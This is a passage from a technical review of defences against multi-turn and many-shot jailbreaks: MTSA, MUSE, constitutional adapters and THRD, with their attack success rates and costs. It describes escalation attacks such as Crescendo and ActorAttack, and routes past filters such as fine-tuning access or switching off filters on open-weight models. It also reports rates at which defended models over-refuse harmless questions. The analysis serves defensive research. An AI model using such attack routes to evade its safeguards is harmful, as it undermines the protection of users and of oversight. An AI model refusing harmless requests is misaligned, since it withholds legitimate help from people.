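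These are the company's own results on fixed prompts, so they reveal little about how well the filter would resist an adaptive attacker. HaloGuard also checks only the input, so it can't stop a harmful reply once a disguised request gets through. It is a reasonable starting point for developers experimenting with the method, but it doesn't reproduce Anthropic's full system.

Anthropic's bounty programmes also assume that the attacker can send messages to the model but can't change it. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that an attacker with access to a commercial fine-tuning service can get past constitutional classifiers with little loss of capability. Open-weight models are even harder to protect, because anyone who runs one can switch off a separate filter.

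## Defences built to hold over a whole conversation

An exchange classifier can catch a harmful reply that makes sense only in light of earlier messages, but it doesn't make the chat model itself any harder to jailbreak. Developers can try to make the model resist attacks for longer, either by training it on attack conversations or by attaching a small trained component. They can also leave the model unchanged and prompt a language model to keep a running risk score for the conversation.

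### Training on attack conversations

Safety training can cover escalation only if its data includes conversations that escalate, and writing these by hand is slow. MTSA and MUSE generate them automatically by having one language model attack another.

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker. In its training examples, each message follows brief reasoning about the conversation so far, so the attacker learns to react to replies instead of following a script. The attacker and the target model then train alternately for three rounds. Each round uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and conversations last up to five turns.

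The target learns to judge a reply by where it leads. When the bookshop's assistant mentions the muddy boots, it gives nothing away yet, so a judge that reads one reply at a time would let it pass. MTSA goes back to that point, takes two different replies, *r* and *r′*, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. If *s* is the conversation so far and *R* and *R′* are the scores, training minimises

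((1/η) [log(π_new(*r*|*s*) / π_old(*r*|*s*)) − log(π_new(*r′*|*s*) / π_old(*r′*|*s*))] − (*R* − *R′*))²

where π_old and π_new are the model before and after the update, and η sets how strongly a difference in scores changes the model. If η is 1 and the endings score 0.9 and 0.2, the loss reaches zero when the odds of *r* over *r′* have doubled, since e^0.7 is about 2. A harmless-looking reply therefore becomes less likely if it tends to lead to a bad ending.

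*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find dangerous points in a conversation. The search simulates many attack conversations, spending more tries on branches that have worked while still exploring others. A point's risk is the share of simulated conversations passing through it in which the attack succeeds. If ten pass through the question about the boots and eight end in a spoiler, that point has a risk of 0.8. MUSE collects the replies at the end of successful attacks and at earlier points above a risk threshold, and has the model rewrite each one more safely. It then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer each rewrite to the original, with the conversation so far as the prompt.

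The table shows attack success rates from MUSE's own tests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model and attack | No extra training | Ordinary DPO | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Chain of Attack | 11.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MUSE's own attack | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Chain of Attack | 39.0% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
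| Qwen 2.5 7B, MUSE's own attack | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

On Llama, ordinary DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests. The difference between 3.5% and 1.5% would then be seven successes versus three, which could be chance. Training on the earlier turns made a clear difference only for ActorAttack on Qwen.

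MUSE's own attack still succeeded on nearly half the requests to the trained Qwen model. The paper labels Llama 3 8B as in-distribution and Qwen as out-of-distribution, apparently because the training conversations came from attacks on Llama. Attack success on Llama 3 70B, also labelled out-of-distribution, fell from 44.5% to 5.5%, so the data may transfer well within a model family and poorly outside it. Developers would do better to generate training conversations with the model they want to protect.

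### How the trained models did in another team's test

Chen and colleagues included MTSA and MUSE in their test of SafeEnd and averaged eight results from two many-shot and two multi-turn attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 76.7% without a defence, 33.3% with MTSA and 30.3% with MUSE. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 45.2% without a defence, 18.8% with MTSA and 17.0% with MUSE.

These are large reductions, but attacks on the trained Llama model still succeeded about a third of the time, compared with 0% to 1.5% in MUSE's own tests on Llama 3 8B. The attacks in this comparison were much stronger, since they broke the undefended model 60% to 96% of the time, and the judge was different. A team testing its own defence also has less reason to make a rival's defence perform well.

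Both methods appear to protect against many-shot jailbreaking as well as they do against escalation, although their training data consisted of escalating conversations. This would be an important result if it held up, but the figures are strangely uniform. With MUSE on Llama, all eight success rates are between 39% and 41% of the undefended rate, and with MTSA, all are between 42% and 45%. The same training would normally protect less evenly against four quite different attacks, so another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

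The training also made the models less useful. Llama's average score on seven general tests fell from 33.9 to 31.3 with MTSA and 32.1 with MUSE. That average mixes percentages with a score out of 10, so the individual results are more informative. Accuracy on school maths fell from 78.1% to 74.8% with MTSA and 75.8% with MUSE, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.5% to 26.0% and 27.0%. MUSE's own tests showed almost no loss in either subject.

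Chen and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B without a defence on maths, science and MT-Bench match, after rounding, those Yan and colleagues give for the older Llama 3 8B. Two different models would rarely match on all three, so some of Chen and colleagues' figures may belong to the older model.

MUSE increased over-refusal. Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions rose from 9.0% to 28.0%, and Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 25.6%. On OKTest, Llama's rate rose from 8.0% to 17.0% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 11.6%. Chen and colleagues give no such figures for MTSA. Guo and colleagues report that their training did not cause over-refusal, and the harmless prompts in every round may have helped prevent it.

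### An adapter made from a constitution

*Constitutional adapters* tests a defence whose training data contains no jailbreaks or harmful requests. The defence uses Kutasov and colleagues' method of training on documents about good conduct, but stores what the model learns in a small separate component that the developer can switch on, off or partly on.

Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents, or 45 million tokens, based on Claude's constitution. About 2,000 are conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma, and the rest are stories about an AI character who behaves well. The model then wrote a second set of almost the same size, based on an invented handbook about careful work. The handbook covers topics such as balancing thoroughness with economy and has no ethical content.

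The researchers trained one component on each set, then subtracted the handbook component from the constitution component. They tried two kinds. The first is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. In Qwen3.5-4B, the main test model, each of these matrices *W* has 2,560 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 10.5 million numbers. The correction is a product *BA*, where *B* has only four columns and *A* only four rows, so it needs just 26,624 numbers. With *C* for the constitution and *K* for the handbook, the subtraction is

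Δ*W* = *B*_C *A*_C − *B*_K *A*_K

and the defended model uses *W* + αΔ*W* in place of *W*. The strength α is 1 by default, and setting it to 0 turns the defence off. Across the eight matrices it changes, the combined adapter has about 426,000 numbers, in a model with more than 4 billion.

The second kind, a steering component, changes the model's activations instead of its weights. At each layer it adds a learned direction *v* to the activations *h* of every token:

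*h* ← *h* + α ReLU(*w* · *h* + *b*) *v*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *w* · *h* + *b* is −2, the component adds nothing, and if it is 3, the component adds three times *v*. The learned numbers *w* and *b* therefore decide when to step in and how strongly. This cut-off means that subtracting one component's numbers from the other's would be meaningless. The system instead calculates the two additions separately, *f*_C(*h*) and *f*_K(*h*), and applies their difference:

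*h* ← *h* + α [*f*_C(*h*) − *f*_K(*h*)]

The researchers trained both kinds of adapter on the base model, then attached them to the finished chat model without further training. A developer could therefore make an adapter without repeating the chat model's own training.

### Why the handbook matters

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless text can weaken its refusals, and it also teaches the model the text's style. A component trained on the constitution documents picks up these side effects along with the principles. The side effects can be serious. With the handbook version of the steering component, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request succeeded on practically all goals, up from 44%.

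Subtracting the handbook component should remove the side effects that the two sets share and leave the effect of the constitution. Reversing the handbook component can't explain the gain by itself. It might have done so if the component had learned the opposite of refusing, because subtracting it would then add refusals. But the researchers found that the directions it had learned were almost at right angles to the direction associated with refusal, and that applying it in reverse, with α at −1, made the model easier to jailbreak.

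The handbook is a good control for style but a weaker one for subject matter. In the constitution documents, an AI is under pressure to do wrong, while the instructions for the handbook documents ruled out competing interests and conflicts between people. Practice at resisting pressure might help regardless of which principles the documents are based on. A third set of documents, with similar dilemmas but not based on a constitution, would show how much the constitution contributes. The two components also trained for different lengths of time. Every constitution run on Qwen used all 16 passes through the data, while every handbook run stopped early.

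### Results by type of attack

The harmful goals came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The table compares the adapters with a short safety instruction in the system prompt and with refusal steering, which adds one fixed direction associated with refusal. It gives approximate attack success rates on Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the paper's undefended rates and average improvements. Each adapter figure averages three training runs.

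| Attack | None | Safety instruction | Refusal steering | Constitution LoRA | LoRA after subtraction | Steering after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed disguises, one try | 35% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Random variations, 75 tries | 76% | 16% | 24% | 26% | 13% | 29% |
| Repeated rewording, 15 tries | 44% | 26% | 4% | 19% | 3% | 14% |
| Crescendo, up to 20 messages | 99% | 96% | 91% | 89% | 75% | 84% |
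| ActorAttack, typically 21 to 27 messages | 95% | 90% | 88% | 77% | 59% | 51% |

The fixed disguises include questions phrased in the past tense and requests hidden in code. Every defence worked fairly well against these, and subtracting the handbook component did not help either kind of adapter. For past-tense questions, the subtraction raised the attack success rate against the LoRA from about 5% to 13%.

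The subtraction made the most difference in conversations. Averaged over Crescendo and ActorAttack, the share of goals on which the attacker failed rose by about 15 percentage points with the constitution components and about 30 after subtraction. It rose by less than 8 points with refusal steering and about 4 with the safety instruction. Both attacks adjusted to the defended model's replies during the test, though neither attacker knew about the defence.

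An improvement of 30 points still leaves the model easy to jailbreak. Even with the best adapter for each attack, Crescendo succeeded on three-quarters of the goals and ActorAttack on half. The results also depended heavily on the training run. With the same method and data, steering after subtraction cut Crescendo's success by 28 points in one run and by less than 4 in another. A developer would need to train several adapters and test each one before choosing.

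A separate audit gave a better result. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to 15 turns and tried to get help with cyber, biological or chemical harm, and Claude Opus 5 scored the outcome from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The undefended model scored 7.0. The safety instruction lowered this to 6.6, refusal steering to 5.3, the subtracted LoRA to 2.5 and subtracted steering to 1.6. The audit used only ten scenarios, so the Crescendo and ActorAttack results are more reliable.

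### Safety instructions fade in long prompts

A system prompt comes first, so each new message moves it further from the model's next reply. To test whether this matters, the researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 history of the horse between the system prompt and a jailbreak. They used two fixed jailbreak templates because padding alone greatly changed how well the other disguises worked on the undefended model.

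The benefit of the safety instructions shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse with them than without them. The adapters and refusal steering, which act on every token, continued to work. Without a defence, the model resisted 45% of these attacks with no padding, 53% with 8,192 tokens of padding and 36% with 65,536.

The researchers suggest that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the text after it grows, as earlier work on long dialogues found. That would explain why the benefit disappears, but not why the instructions ended up doing harm. Distance from the system prompt also can't be the whole reason that instructions fail against escalation, because the safety instruction barely hindered Crescendo, which had at most ten turns here and probably far fewer than 65,000 tokens.

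Refusal examples at the start of a prompt may lose their effect in the same way, which would fit SafeEnd's better results with a refusal at the end. The padding experiment kept its instructions at the start, so it doesn't show whether repeating them after the user's message would have worked as well as the adapters.

### What the adapter costs

At the default strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, averaged over XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. This average understates the change because the undefended model already refused 76% of the OR-Bench questions, which left little room for an increase. On XSTest, refusals rose from 5% to about 24% with the subtracted LoRA, and the three training runs ranged from 12% to 40%.

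| Test | None | Safety instruction | LoRA after subtraction | Steering after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 74% | 74% | 70% | 71% |
| School maths | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Coding | 46% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Tool use | 78% | 77% | 64% | 65% |

The paper describes these losses as moderate, which is fair for knowledge and maths. But subtracting the LoRA, the best defence against Crescendo, removed nearly half of the model's coding ability, which is too much for a coding assistant that would use the defence all the time.

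The developer could keep the strength low and raise it only for suspicious conversations. When the researchers varied the strength, the subtracted LoRA protected better against multi-turn attacks than refusal steering did at the same level of over-refusal. They did not measure coding or tool use at each strength, so it is unclear how quickly these abilities recover as the strength falls. The developer would also need a monitor that detects attacks in time, which is difficult when the early messages of an attack look harmless.

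The tests covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. The effects in Llama, Gemma and Nemotron models were generally similar but somewhat smaller and more variable, with only one training run each. The researchers did not test an attacker who can see the adapter and search for inputs that defeat it. They also did not compare the adapter with full constitutional training, and they expect it to add less to a model that has already had that training.

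### Scoring the conversation as it develops

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs no training. It prompts a language model to score the current message for risk, from 1 to 5, and to judge whether the conversation history shows harmful intent. In certain cases, such as when the message is of medium risk, the language model also checks whether the chat model's latest reply could help someone cause harm.

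A formula combines the three. If *R* is the score of the current message, the total is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(*aH*² + *bE*²)

where *H* and *E* are the judgements of the history and the reply from the previous turn. Each is zero if that judgement found no problem and a fixed positive number if it did, and *a* and *b* are weights. The model answers normally if the total is 2 or less, answers under safety constraints if it is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5. THRD also adds a penalty if the total has not fallen over three turns in a row.

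Suppose *a* and *b* are 0.5 and a bad judgement counts as 2. The question about the muddy boots scores 3, so by itself it would get a cautious answer. If both earlier judgements were bad, the square root is 2 and the factor in front of it is 0.5, so the total is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and the assistant refuses. The factor falls to zero for a message that scores 5, which the assistant would refuse whatever the history.

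After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation, so an attacker can't back up and try a smaller step there. THRD checks each reply only after the user has received it, so it can't block a harmful answer as an exchange classifier can, and can only be stricter on the next turn.

Ma and colleagues compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences designed for single messages, which they ran separately on each turn. X-Teaming uses several models to plan and adapt an attack, while Tempest searches many branches of a conversation at once. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions.

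| Model and defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

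Checking each message separately stopped Tempest but not X-Teaming. On Llama, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 1.6% to 26.1% when Ma and colleagues removed THRD's judgement of the conversation history, and to 33.3% when they also removed its judgement of the reply. THRD caught only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first turn, and most of the rest at the second. This is good evidence that a defence against escalation should take earlier turns into account.

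The order of those turns seems to matter much less. Shuffling the history raised Tempest's success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. Ma and colleagues take this to confirm that THRD uses the sequence, but with 100 requests the differences are too small to show whether it does.

The comparison leaves out the most relevant defences, MTSA and MUSE. Ma and colleagues state that no existing defence specifically targets multi-turn jailbreaks, although both had appeared the year before. They acknowledge that an attack designed around THRD's prompts or scoring might succeed more often, and that harmful intent spread over a much longer conversation might go undetected. The X-Teaming conversations in their tests had at most seven turns.

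General knowledge and maths scores fell by no more than 1.5 points. Delay is a bigger problem, since the checks add about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single consumer graphics card. Most of that time is spent reading the conversation history.

The over-refusal figures are probably too favourable for real use. XSTest consists of single questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of letting one false alarm end a conversation. If each harmless message had an independent 2% chance of a wrongful refusal, about a third of harmless 20-message conversations would end in one. Ma and colleagues also chose the wording of the risk prompt and the thresholds partly by their effect on over-refusal, apparently measured on the same questions. Someone should test THRD on long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

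### Choosing between the approaches

| | MTSA and MUSE | Constitutional adapters | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | The model's weights, an attacking model and about 4 to 6 hours of training for an 8B model | Control of the running model, and two large sets of synthetic documents | Extra calls to a language model |
| Main costs | Some loss of general ability, and much more over-refusal with MUSE | More over-refusal, and large losses in coding and tool use | 15 to 22 seconds per turn, and no recovery from a false alarm |
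| Important gaps in testing | Current commercial models, and an outside check of MTSA's over-refusal | Many-shot jailbreaking, larger models and attacks on the adapter itself | Long harmless conversations, and attackers who know the scoring rule |

THRD is the only one of these defences that a developer could add to a commercial model without access to its weights, although Ma and colleagues tested it only on small open models. Someone who runs an open model can use any of the defences. An adapter at full strength is the hardest to justify if the model has to write code or use tools.

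The attack success rates aren't enough to choose between these defences. X-Teaming succeeded on 24.5% of HarmBench requests against MUSE in Chen and colleagues' test and on 1.6% against THRD in Ma and colleagues', but the two tests used different models and judges. ActorAttack is the only attack in both MUSE's own tests and the adapter tests. Without a defence, it succeeded 57% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B in MUSE's tests and 95% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B in the adapter tests, so the defended rates can't be compared directly.

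A fair comparison would test all of these defences on the same model, using the same live attacks, number of messages and judge. It should also include human attackers, who did much better than automated ones in Li and colleagues' 2024 tests.
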